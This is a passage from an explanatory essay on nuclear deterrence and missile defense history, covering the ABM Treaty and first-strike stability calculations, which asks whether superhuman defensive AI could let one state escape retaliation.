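# Superhuman defensive AI and the destabilizing logic of strategic defense

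## What is strategic defense, and what would AI change?

Strategic defense is any means of protecting a country from a rival's most destructive attack. Examples include rockets that shoot down incoming missiles, shelters for the population, and computer networks that an enemy cannot break into. Between nuclear-armed states, the most destructive attack is a nuclear one, so most ideas about strategic defense come from the study of nuclear war.

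Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that publishes the count, thinks that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert.

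### Deterrence and the second strike

On the usual account, deterrence keeps these states from attacking one another. *Deterrence* (2020), a U.S. Air Force doctrine paper, uses the American military's official definition, which is a credible threat of unacceptable counteraction, together with the adversary's belief that acting would do it more harm than good. Deterrence therefore depends on the adversary's expectations, and a stockpile won't deter an adversary who doesn't believe its owner would use it, or could use it in time.

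A first strike, an attack made before the other side has attacked, is the hard case for deterrence. If it is a counterforce strike, one aimed at the rival's nuclear forces, it may destroy the weapons meant for retaliation. Deterrence therefore depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) used two gunfighters to explain when a nuclear balance is stable. Either man can kill the other, but the one who shoots first survives, so each has a reason to hurry. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by shooting first. For Schelling, a nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back by attacking first. An arsenal's value therefore depends on how much of it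 would survive an attack, as well as on its size. By this reckoning, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a one-in-ten chance of surviving.

Nuclear-armed states therefore go to great trouble to keep some of their weapons safe from a first strike. The United States spreads its weapons across hardened missile silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China move some of their missiles around on large trucks. Britain relies on submarines alone. *The Logic of Nuclear Deterrence* (Ogilvie-White, 2020) lists the need for a second-strike capability among the key assumptions that believers in deterrence share.

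Deterrence also limits what a strong state can demand in peacetime. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave the example of the United States and Russia in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. The American economy is roughly 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, but the United States can extract only so much from Russia, because Russia can raise the risk of nuclear war over matters it cares about enough. Deterrence protects only vital interests. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, since the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States.

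### Three routes to cancelling retaliation

To escape this restraint, a state would have to make its rival's second strike fail. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same 80,000 Hours interview, named three ways: destroying the weapons, cutting the command links, or stopping the missiles in flight.

Destroying the weapons in what strategists call a "splendid" first strike means finding all of them and hitting them at nearly the same moment. Silos do not move, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit. Missile trucks hide under netting and bridges and in tunnels. Submarines are harder still to find, because seawater blocks radar and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the strike fails if it misses even one boat.

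Cutting the command links means leaving the weapons intact but stopping the order to fire from reaching them. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites that detect the heat of a launch, early-warning radars, command posts and radio stations. An attacker could bomb some of these, jam others and perhaps hack a few. States prepare for such attacks too. Some command bunkers lie about 700 meters underground, and each British missile submarine carries a letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions on what to do if the country no longer exists.

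Of these routes, strategic defense is the one that stops missiles in flight. A country can maintain a missile shield for decades without attacking anyone, whereas sinking a rival's submarines is an act of war and breaking into its command network looks much like the start of one. But the routes can also be combined. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, observes that the stronger a nation's missile defense is, the less thorough its first strike has to be.

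### How a missile flies, and what a defense consists of

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts. One with a range of more than 5,500 kilometers is an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of how the United States might stop North Korean missiles, divides the flight into three phases, each with advantages and disadvantages for the defender.

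- **Boost phase.** The engines burn for three to five minutes and produce a bright plume that sensors can easily see. The trouble is distance. An interceptor has to reach the missile within those minutes, so it must wait close to the launch site, on a drone or aircraft for example, or else in orbit.
- **Midcourse phase.** The engines stop and the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the continental United States. This is the longest opportunity. But the warhead has company: the spent final stage, scraps of insulation, perhaps decoys. In a vacuum a light balloon and a heavy warhead travel along the same path, and the defender has to tell them apart. Engineers call this task discrimination.
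- **Terminal phase.** The warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometers and reaches its target in less than a minute. Interceptors for this phase must stand very near whatever they protect.

The whole trip from North Korea to Boston takes about 40 minutes.

Any defense against such a missile needs sensors to detect and follow it, interceptors to hit it, and a command network that connects the two. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes the American version, which has radars and satellites around the world, interceptors on land and at sea, and a "battle management" system that turns sensor data into orders to fire. An interceptor is a rocket that carries a kill vehicle, a device that in most modern American systems destroys its target by colliding with it. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for use against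 ICBMs, intended to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. Against the arsenals of Russia and China, the United States relies on its own nuclear forces, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Other weapons fly differently. Cruise missiles stay under power and can maneuver. The Arms Control Association explains that hypersonic glide vehicles ride a rocket up, then travel along the upper atmosphere and change course on the way. Air defense, which deals with aircraft, drones and cruise missiles, uses the same basic parts over shorter distances and usually against slower targets.

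The American Physical Society concludes that a defense against nuclear missiles protects decisively only when it is nearly perfect, because a single warhead over a large American city could kill a million people. Stopping nine missiles out of ten would be a great success if they carried ordinary explosives. But suppose 100 nuclear warheads are on their way and the defense has the same independent chance of stopping each one. At 90 percent, about ten get through. To have a better-than-even chance of stopping them all, the defense needs a success rate of about 99.3 percent per warhead.

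### What "superhuman" means for a defense

Defensive AI is an AI system built or permitted for protection. It may track missiles, direct interceptors, or find and fix flaws in software. Researchers often use "superhuman" to describe performance on a particular task, though the word can suggest a machine that surpasses people at everything. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes a scale on which a system is "competent" at a task if it outperforms half of people, "expert" if it outperforms 90 percent, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everybody. The Go-playing program AlphaGo is superhuman on this scale, but only at Go. The examples in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also include Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins more accurately than the best scientists.

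A defensive system is superhuman if it does one of its jobs faster, more accurately or more cheaply than any human team could. Three of these jobs matter most.

Tracking comes first in any engagement. The software takes noisy signals from many radars and satellites, works out which come from the same object, and predicts where that object will be in a few minutes. It also has to distinguish warheads from decoys, a task called discrimination. No team of people could do all this by hand for hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, so computers already do much of the work, and the question is how much better they could get.

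Assigning interceptors is a problem of allocation under time pressure. Invented numbers show what is at stake. A defender has 40 interceptors, each with an even chance of hitting what it aims at, and ten objects are approaching, of which four are warheads and six are decoys. If the defender cannot tell them apart, it sends four interceptors at each object, and its chance of stopping all four warheads is about 77 percent. If it can pick out the warheads it sends ten at each, and the chance rises above 99 percent. The rockets are the same in both cases. (Real interceptors may share a fault that makes them all miss together, so the true gain would be smaller.)

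The remaining job is finding and repairing software flaws before an intruder gets in. This is where AI has made the most publicly known progress. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists, among the achievements of today's leading models, a run reported by OpenAI in which AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Each flaw would have let someone with limited access to a machine gain powers over it that they should not have.

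An attacker can respond to a good shield by building more missiles, so the cost of defense matters as well as its accuracy. The cost-exchange ratio is the amount a defender must spend to cancel one more unit of the attacker's spending. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender spends ten dollars for each of the attacker's and loses the arms race even if every interceptor hits. AI that took over most of the design and engineering work could lower the defender's costs even if it didn't make interceptors more accurate.

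None of these jobs requires an AI with goals of its own. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines narrow AI as a system trained for one task or a family of tasks, excellent within its domain but without general intelligence. A missile tracker, which only turns radar signals into estimates of position, fits that description. Scholars of strategy often limit themselves to such systems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, for instance, deals with algorithms for specific tasks and sets general AI aside. The distinction is less clear in network defense, where the models that find flaws today are mostly general ones, though people still choose the tasks they are used for. Any danger from a perfect missile tracker comes from what it would allow its owner to do.

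### Two rivals, one of them immune

If each of Schelling's gunfighters could now count on shooting back, they would leave each other alone despite their mutual dislike. But if one of them then put on a bulletproof coat, the other's ability to shoot back would no longer deter him.

Suppose two men have revolvers, and one of them has a tailor make him a bulletproof coat. He has not fired at anyone, and he may mean it when he says he only wants to stay alive. Nobody would call the coat a weapon, but it lets him shoot the other man without being hurt by return fire, so he can now demand the other man's horse. If the other man had seen the tailor at work, he would have had to decide whether to shoot before the coat was finished.

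Goldstein and Salib imagine that AI lets one country disable all its rivals' nuclear weapons, and they expect that such a country could demand tribute or annex large parts of the world. A shield that stopped every warhead would leave the rivals in much the same position, even though they would still have their missiles. It would also protect the country from an accidental launch or an attack ordered by an irrational leader. But Winter-Levy notes that even with a perfect missile defense, a country would have to worry about bombs that an enemy smuggled in or sent by underwater drone.

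The United States and the Soviet Union took the problem seriously enough to limit their own missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Most current proposals for restricting AI would not restrict defensive systems, and some would explicitly allow narrow tools that people direct. Could an AI that only protects its owner make war more likely, or let one state dominate the others, while appearing harmless?

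## Why did the superpowers agree to limit their shields?

At first, few people in either superpower thought a shield could be dangerous. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building one around Moscow, the American military wanted one too, and the Soviet premier didn't see why protection should count as a threat. In 1972 both governments signed a treaty of unlimited duration that left most of their citizens open to nuclear attack.

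### A shield around Moscow

In the 1950s the United States built a nationwide network of fighters, radars and anti-aircraft missiles to defend against Soviet bombers. Nothing could stop the ICBMs that came next, and they could destroy the network, so Washington dismantled most of it. *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, the National Academies' history of the negotiations, describes the Army's first answer to the ICBM, an interceptor called Nike-Zeus. It could destroy one or a few warheads if they arrived slowly, but President Eisenhower refused to put it into production because a massive attack would have overwhelmed it.

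The Soviet Union paraded a large interceptor in Moscow in 1964 and then built an ABM system around the city. American planners made worst-case assumptions about Soviet defenses. The Defense Science Board's *Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966) refers to a defense of Soviet "cities", though only Moscow ever got one, and to concern that it might stop a substantial portion of American missiles. The United States was already hurrying to deploy penetration aids, which are decoys and other devices that help warheads get past a defense.

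Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, wanted something more reliable than decoys, which might not fool Soviet radars. Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile carry several real warheads to separate targets, and enough real warheads would overwhelm any defense that could be built at the time. According to the National Academies, the United States decided to develop MIRVs largely in response to the Moscow system. That system therefore helped increase the number of warheads aimed at the Soviet Union as a whole.

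The Joint Chiefs of Staff instead concluded from Moscow's shield that the United States needed its own. Military supporters of an American shield argued that if it set off an arms race, the Soviet Union couldn't afford to compete and the United States could stay ahead. President Lyndon Johnson met the chiefs, McNamara and several past and present science advisers on January 4, 1967, to discuss the matter (White House, *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967*, 1967). He chose a compromise McNamara had proposed, which was to include money for an ABM system in the budget but withhold it while diplomats tried to negotiate limits with Moscow.

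### McNamara's argument and Kosygin's reply

*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* predicted that an American shield would make the Soviet Union enlarge its offensive force. The risk of a Soviet attack would be no lower, and the damage from one would not shrink "in any meaningful sense."

In private McNamara put numbers on this. If the United States spent $10 billion on a defense, the Soviet Union did nothing in response, and the United States then struck first, 70 million Soviet citizens would die but only 15 million Americans would. He reasoned that no Soviet government could accept that, so it would add missiles until it could once again kill about 80 million Americans after being struck. The United States would then have to expand both its shield and its own missiles, and he expected this to go on for two decades.

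Johnson took McNamara along when he met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, but the talks went badly. According to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, Kosygin blamed offensive weapons, which both countries had developed "beyond reason", rather than ABM systems. He complained of a "commercial approach" to the question and said he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that two days later he objected that the Americans seemed to want talks only on defensive systems. Johnson assured him that they meant both kinds, and Kosygin turned to Vietnam and the Middle East.

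Kosygin's main demand was reasonable, although people often retell this as the story of a Russian who hadn't grasped nuclear strategy. He would not give up a defense while the weapons it defended against kept multiplying, and McNamara himself told him at lunch that the limits should cover both offense and defense. Opinion in Moscow was also less settled than it looked. In a conversation that August, preserved by the National Security Archive (1967), the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, indicated to an American official that his government had been debating the question at length. He also thought it was a mistake for McNamara to speak before so large an audience at Glassboro instead of privately to Kosygin.

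With no date set for talks and Congress pressing for a shield, Johnson gave in and agreed to deploy one. McNamara announced the decision in San Francisco on September 18, 1967, at the end of a long speech arguing against such a deployment. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) includes the speech's central passage, which describes a nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon" in which a heavy American shield would give the Soviet Union a strong motive to add enough offensive power to cancel it.

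The speech also explains why McNamara thought the offense could always win. In *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, McNamara (1967) said the United States kept more than 2,200 weapons on alert. Four hundred of them, at a megaton each, would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Even to limit the damage to that level, a Soviet shield would have had to stop more than 1,800 weapons, and the United States could then have built more.

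He announced a "thin" system called Sentinel, meant to stop a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch. He said there were only "marginal grounds" for building it. Time's *The ABM* reported a joke of the day that Sentinel was a defense against Republicans, and attributed the decision to domestic politics at least as much as to foreign threats.

### How to beat a shield cheaply

In March 1968, the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin set out the technical case against Sentinel for the general public in *Scientific American*. Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during World War II, and Garwin had designed the first hydrogen bomb test device. They argued that an attacker could defeat Sentinel, or any other system then being considered, with tactics and devices that cost far less than the defense.

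Sentinel was to have two interceptors, both with nuclear warheads. Spartan would fly several hundred kilometers and explode in space, with a blast large enough to work even if it missed by a wide margin. An attacker could counter it with balloons or chaff, a cloud of thin metal strips that reflect radar. Sprint, with a range of 40 kilometers, would launch after the atmosphere had stripped away the light decoys and intercept whatever remained. Balloons would not work against Sprint, but it protected only the area nearby, and an attacker could send more warheads at a city than the city had Sprints.

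The radars were weaker still, because a few large, fragile ones guided all the interceptors and an attacker could aim at those first. The attacker could also blind them by exploding a nuclear weapon high in the air, which would leave a region that radar couldn't penetrate for some minutes. The defender's own interceptors would have the same effect. The cost-exchange ratio therefore strongly favored the attacker.

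### Three objections that people run together

Opponents of ABM systems tended to argue together that shields would not work, would drive a buildup, and would tempt a first strike. These claims rest on different facts, so some can be true even if others are false.

Better engineering can make a shield work, but whether the shield leads to an arms buildup depends on how the rival responds. Even a useless shield can lead to one, because planners who can't test an enemy's defense tend to assume that it works. A very good and very cheap shield might not, if the rival couldn't afford to keep up.

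The claim about first strikes is compatible with the claim that shields don't work only because a first strike would destroy many of the victim's missiles. A shield that fails against a full attack might cope with the weakened retaliation that followed. Nobody would start a war trusting an unreliable shield if they expected to face a full attack.

McNamara relied mostly on the first two objections. He told his San Francisco audience that the Soviet Union had no first-strike capability and could not get one in the foreseeable future, because the United States would never let its forces become that weak. In his private figures, he included the first-strike danger only as the case that Soviet planners would have to prepare for.

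By 1972 the emphasis had shifted. In the preamble to the ABM Treaty (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1972), the two governments declared that limiting missile defenses would do much toward "curbing the race in strategic offensive arms" and would lower the risk of nuclear war. The State Department (1972), in its letter sending the treaty to President Nixon, singled out these statements as part of the treaty's rationale. The preamble states the buildup argument explicitly but only implies the first-strike argument, since it does not explain how a shield might bring on a war.

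The two governments did not suggest in the preamble that shields would fail. The belief that they would fail made the treaty easy to accept, because neither side thought it was giving up much protection. But a state can avoid wasting its own money without a treaty, whereas the other two objections call for an agreement. Those two would also still apply if the technology improved. If computers made interceptors reliable, the first-strike argument would get stronger.

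### From Glassboro to the treaty

The Soviet Union agreed to negotiate about nine months after the Sentinel announcement. At the time of the announcement, an expert at the Rand Corporation, quoted in Time's *The Missing Card*, called the decision a sound diplomatic move because it gave Washington something to bargain with. The timing fits that view, though it proves little. Soviet missile forces were also catching up with American ones, which made a freeze more attractive to Moscow than it had been in 1967.

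The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until November 1969. Meanwhile, Nixon had turned Sentinel into a defense of missile silos, renamed Safeguard, and the Senate approved its first phase by 51 votes to 50. In the talks, the Soviet Union now wanted a treaty on ABM systems alone, which Kosygin had refused to discuss at Glassboro, while the United States now insisted on limiting offensive weapons as well. In 1971 they settled on a permanent treaty for defenses and a temporary agreement for offensive missiles. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both on May 26, 1972, and the Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

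The treaty barred both countries from deploying a nationwide defense or laying the groundwork for one. Each could have two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with no more than 100 interceptors and 100 launchers at each. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they couldn't merge into a regional shield. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States kept its silo defense near Grand Forks, North Dakota, but decided it wasn't worth the trouble and shut it down within about two years.

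The superpowers chose a limit of a hundred interceptors because so few could do very little against an arsenal of thousands of warheads. According to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, a summary of the agreement, each country left "unchallenged the penetration capability" of the other's retaliatory missiles.

The treaty lasted thirty years. Either party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice on December 13, 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002. Bush wanted to build defenses against new missile threats and considered the treaty an outdated constraint. According to NTI, a Washington organization that works on nuclear risks, President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, because Russian missiles could overcome any such defense.

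### The case for defending people

Some Americans had rejected this reasoning from the start. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that a full ABM system might save 50 to 80 million American lives in an all-out war.

McNamara's private figures don't really contradict this. He agreed that a shield would save tens of millions of people if the Soviet Union did not respond. He disagreed with the military about whether the Soviets would respond and whether they could afford to.

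Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, made the most developed case for defense, notably in *Foreign Affairs* in 1969. He thought that a government should care more about keeping its own citizens alive than about being able to kill the enemy's, and that it was grotesque to arrange matters so that any failure of deterrence would kill as many people as possible. He popularized the acronym MAD, for mutual assured destruction, to mock the policy. He wanted arms control between the superpowers to restrict offensive missiles and leave room for defenses, which would become more effective as the number of missiles fell. Kosygin's instinct at Glassboro had been similar.

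Brennan's world might be safer than McNamara's once it existed, but the treaty's supporters doubted that two suspicious rivals could reach it by adding interceptors gradually. While both sides still have large arsenals, the first to build a shield gains an advantage, and the other has a strong reason to add missiles before it agrees to cut any.

### Did the treaty restrain the arms race?

Later critics objected more simply that the treaty had not done what its authors promised. In *Clinton's ABM Treaty Muddle*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring and Holmes (1995) noted that the Soviet Union had just over 2,000 deliverable strategic warheads in 1972 and more than 12,000 by 1990. If the purpose was to limit offensive arms, they wrote, the treaty was a colossal failure. Spring (1998), in *The ABM*, added that the American arsenal had also grown rapidly. The exact totals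 are Heritage's, but the treaty's defenders did not deny the growth, and they counted more than 11,000 strategic weapons on each side around 1990.

Most of the growth in warheads came from MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads. The temporary agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. A country with 1,000 single-warhead missiles could refit them to carry six each and have 6,000 warheads without building a new launcher. The agreement did not cover bombers at all. The superpowers had limited offensive weapons more loosely than shields, which allowed their offensive arsenals to grow.

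MIRVs complicate the critics' case, because they are also the best evidence that shields feed an arms race. The United States developed them largely to get past the Moscow system, and the Soviet Union then copied them. But they also complicate the case made by McNamara's side, because the United States kept fitting its missiles with multiple warheads after 1972, when it knew that it would face at most 200 Soviet interceptors, and later 100. By then MIRVs had other uses, such as destroying several enemy silos with one missile.

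The warhead count does not refute the claim that shields cause buildups, because a buildup without a shield would only show that buildups have other causes as well. It would count against the claim if one side had built a large shield and the other had not responded. The nearest real case is air defense, which the treaty did not limit. The Soviet Union deployed more than 10,000 anti-aircraft missiles, and the United States responded by adapting its bombers to fly low and jam radars, and later by adding cruise missiles and stealth aircraft.

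The count refutes the hope that limiting shields would be enough to curb the race, but it doesn't show how much worse the race would have been without the treaty. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, said in 1985 that when the Moscow system first appeared, the government had studied expanding the American force to between 40,000 and 50,000 warheads. That is far more than the United States later deployed, but the government had only studied the expansion and might have rejected it on cost alone.

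Spring and Holmes also argued the reverse, that the prospect of an American shield made Moscow more willing to make a deal. They pointed out that real cuts in offensive weapons came only after President Reagan committed the United States to the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program for a nationwide missile shield that began in 1983. Yet when the two countries signed their first treaty to reduce strategic arms, in 1991, the ABM Treaty was still in force and the United States had deployed no part of Reagan's shield.

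The evidence from the end of the treaty is also inconclusive. When the American withdrawal was already certain, the United States and Russia signed a new agreement to cut their deployed warheads by about two-thirds. But three weeks later, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, a separate treaty on warhead cuts, and gave the withdrawal as one of its reasons.

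## How can a shield make a first strike more tempting?

The first-strike argument behind the ABM Treaty takes only a little arithmetic to explain.

### One shield, two wars

Suppose Country B has 1,000 warheads. Country A has 300 interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of hitting its target, and fires two at each warhead it targets. A targeted warhead has a 9 percent chance of getting past both (0.3 × 0.3).

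If B attacks first and fires everything, A has enough interceptors to engage 150 warheads. It stops about 136 of them, and about 864 of B's warheads land.

Now suppose A attacks first, and its counterforce strike leaves B with only 50 warheads. B fires them all in a ragged retaliation, meaning a small, poorly coordinated reply with whatever survives a first strike. A's shield tries to intercept all 50, and four or five land.

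| | B attacks first | A attacks first |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads B fires | 1,000 | 50 |
| Warheads that land without a shield | 1,000 | 50 |
| Warheads that land with the shield | about 864 | 4 or 5 |
| Share stopped | 14% | 91% |

The shield stops more warheads in the first war than in the second, but A cares about the ones that get through. A country hit by 864 warheads is hardly better off than one hit by 1,000, while a country hit by four or five might recover. So the shield is nearly useless to A if A waits for an attack, and valuable if A starts the war.

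Strong defenses often favor peace between ordinary armies. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The best outcome comes when defense has a large advantage, because attacking is then difficult and deterring an attack takes few arms. Defense in that model protects the victim of an attack, but a missile shield can also protect the attacker by stopping the victim's retaliation.

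The example depends heavily on A's ability to destroy 95 percent of B's warheads. If B kept 500 of them safe at sea, about 364 would land after A's first strike, and no sane government would try it. A shield makes a first strike tempting only if A can also destroy most of B's weapons before they are launched, so AI that could find submarines and mobile launchers matters as well as AI that guides interceptors. A could therefore reassure B by cutting the weapons it would use for such a strike, without giving up the shield. *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Glaser and Fetter 2001) includes cuts in these American counterforce weapons among the ways to reduce Russian fears of an American shield.

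### When interceptors fail together

The arithmetic so far treats interceptor failures as independent. But interceptors of the same type share sensors and software, so a decoy that fools one may fool them all.

Suppose there is one chance in five that B's decoys defeat the whole system, and that otherwise each interceptor has an 87.5 percent chance of a hit. The average chance of a hit is still 70 percent. Against 50 warheads, the shield now usually lets through one or none, but one time in five it lets through all 50. The expected number of warheads that land rises from 4.5 to more than 10.

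Extra interceptors no longer help much either. If failures were independent, firing six interceptors at each of the 50 warheads would cut the expected number landing to about 0.04. With the shared weakness, it stays at about 10 however many interceptors A fires, because the later ones chase the same balloon as the first.

A first strike would therefore expose A to a 20 percent chance of losing perhaps 50 cities. That risk ought to deter A's leaders, but B can't count on it, because neither government knows whether the real chance is one in five, one in fifty or nine in ten. A has tested its interceptors only against its own imitations of B's decoys, and B has never seen its decoys tried against A's interceptors.

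### What B does about it

B can land 864 warheads if it launches before A's missiles arrive, but only four or five if it waits and A strikes. B therefore has a reason to launch early.

B might attack at the start of a serious crisis. Defense Priorities (2025), a Washington research group that favors military restraint, compares such a state to someone who expects to be shot whatever he does and so grabs for the gun. But attacking first won't save B if A has submarines at sea, so B would be acting more from despair than from calculation.

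It makes more sense for B to launch on warning, firing as soon as its satellites and radars detect an attack, while its missiles are still in their silos. A would then know that its first strike would probably hit empty silos. This restores deterrence, but only as long as B's warning system makes no mistakes. Glaser and Fetter warned that Russian reactions to an American shield could raise the risk of an accidental Russian launch, and that the shield was unlikely to protect against one. In the example, a false alarm in B would result in 864 warheads hitting A.

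B also has calmer options, such as sending more submarines to sea, moving its missile trucks out of their garrisons, or defending its silos. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, argued that such steps make war less likely, though many people think that putting nuclear forces on alert brings it closer. In a memoir published in 2008 by RAND, a research organization that works for the American military, he reasoned that when forces are harder to destroy, their owner loses less by waiting and the enemy loses more by attacking. He therefore thought leaders should welcome these steps early in a crisis. He preferred forces that were safe every day, since their safety doesn't depend on anyone making the right decision under pressure.

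The United States has partly accepted B's point of view, and its policy is not to defend the homeland against large nuclear powers. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which favors stronger missile defense, the reasoning behind this policy is that a protected United States might feel confident enough to start a nuclear war, and a rival that feared this might feel pressure to strike first.

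### Measuring the temptation

Kent and his colleague David Thaler quantified this reasoning in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989). Crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation, depends partly on panic, bad information and misread intentions. Kent did not believe anyone could measure those, so he and Thaler measured only the part that comes from the weapons, which they called first-strike stability.

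As Kent's memoir explains, they began with what a nuclear war would cost each side. A country's cost is the share of its own "value" that the war destroys, plus a fraction of the enemy's value that survives. Value includes people, war industry, military forces and the national leadership. With the fraction they used, the formula is

cost = own damage + 0.3 × (1 − enemy's damage).

If each side loses 70 percent of its value, each has a cost of 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79. Each country's cost of striking first is divided by its cost of striking second, and the two countries' ratios are multiplied to give an index between zero and one. An index of one means neither side gains anything by striking first, while an index near zero means at least one side gains a great deal.

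Kent also thought that strategists misjudged the cost of waiting, because they usually compared striking first with peace, which has no cost. In a deep crisis, though, a leader may expect the other side to attack. The cost of waiting is then the cost of going second multiplied by the probability of an attack. Each country's ratio is therefore the probability of an enemy attack above which striking first looks less costly than waiting.

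To apply this to A and B with invented figures, suppose that hundreds of warheads destroy 80 percent of a country's value, 50 destroy 35 percent, and four or five destroy 5 percent. A can destroy 80 percent of B whether it strikes first or second.

Without the shield, A's loss is 0.41 if it strikes first and 0.86 if it strikes second, a ratio of 0.48. A should therefore wait unless it thinks B is about as likely as not to attack. With the shield, the loss from striking first falls to 0.11 and the ratio to 0.13. A then does better by striking first if it thinks the chance that B will attack is above about one in eight.

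B's ratio falls only from 0.86 to 0.79, because B suffers terribly either way. But B knows that A now needs much less provocation to strike, so B thinks an attack is more likely and readies its missiles. A notices this and raises its own estimate of the chance that B will attack. That estimate needs to reach only 13 percent for a first strike to look worthwhile to A.

The index for the pair falls from 0.41 to 0.10. These figures depend on the damage estimates and on the choice of 0.3, and Kent mostly used the index to compare sets of forces, without claiming that it measured the absolute danger. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) examined the real American and Soviet forces of the time and found no undue instability. It also found that cutting the number of weapons did little for stability and could even reduce it, because the types of weapons and how each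 side based them mattered more.

### Two shields

Giving both sides equally good shields might not be safe, even though it seems fair. In an example from Kent's memoir, each superpower has a shield that can stop 3,800 missile warheads. The Soviet Union has 7,000 warheads, of which 5,000 are useful against missile silos. The United States has 5,000, of which 1,500 are useful against silos.

If the United States strikes first, the Soviet shield stops all 1,500 warheads aimed at Soviet silos. The Soviet Union then retaliates with all 7,000 of its warheads, and 3,200 get through the American shield. If the Soviet Union strikes first, 1,200 of the warheads it uses against silos get through and destroy much of the American land-based force. The United States retaliates with its remaining 3,800 warheads, most of them on submarines, but the Soviet shield stops them all.

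Kent called the Soviet position "conditional survival". The country can survive a nuclear war, at least as far as missiles are concerned, but only on condition that it starts the war. The United States cannot survive either way. The shields are equal, but they have magnified a difference in the offensive forces that had mattered much less before. (The example leaves out bombers, which could still have reached the Soviet Union, and assumes that each shield stops a fixed number of warheads without fail.)

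Kent and Thaler then calculated the index for many combinations of shields, using the forces of about 1989. The index was high when neither side had a shield and when both had very good ones. It fell into what Kent called a "sinkhole" when the American shield could stop roughly 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet one roughly 2,000 to 5,000. In that range, each side could greatly reduce the damage to itself by striking first. When Kent showed the chart to a senior official of Reagan's missile defense program, the official said "This is where we want to be" and pointed near the lowest point.

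The index of first-strike stability was also fairly high when only one side had a very good shield. The protected side suffered little and the other side suffered severely no matter who struck first, so neither had a reason to hurry. But the protected side could still dominate the other by making demands, which the index doesn't measure.

Two countries moving from no shields to excellent ones would need years to do it, and would have to avoid the sinkhole along the way. Kent and DeValk (1986), in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, thought the countries could do this safely in some conditions. A safe transition became less likely if the shields were themselves easy to attack, or if both sides kept adding silo-killing weapons without making their own missiles harder to destroy. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that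 building nationwide shields in competition with the other side's missiles generally made a first strike more tempting. They thought a small shield might stop accidental launches and attacks by third countries without this effect, but the first phase of the planned American system looked too big.

The political scientist Charles Glaser's 1984 article "Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad" is the best-known statement of the view that once two countries both had excellent shields, they could be worse off than with none. One reason is that such a balance is fragile. A way to get ten more warheads through would change little if each side could already land thousands. But if neither side could land any, it would let one side destroy ten cities while the other could destroy none. Each side would search for such a method and fear that the other had already found it.

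### Danger without a disarming strike

In all of these cases, the danger comes from one side's ability to destroy most of the other's weapons. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003), the political scientist Robert Powell found a second danger that doesn't require this ability. He modeled a confrontation between the United States and a small nuclear state such as North Korea.

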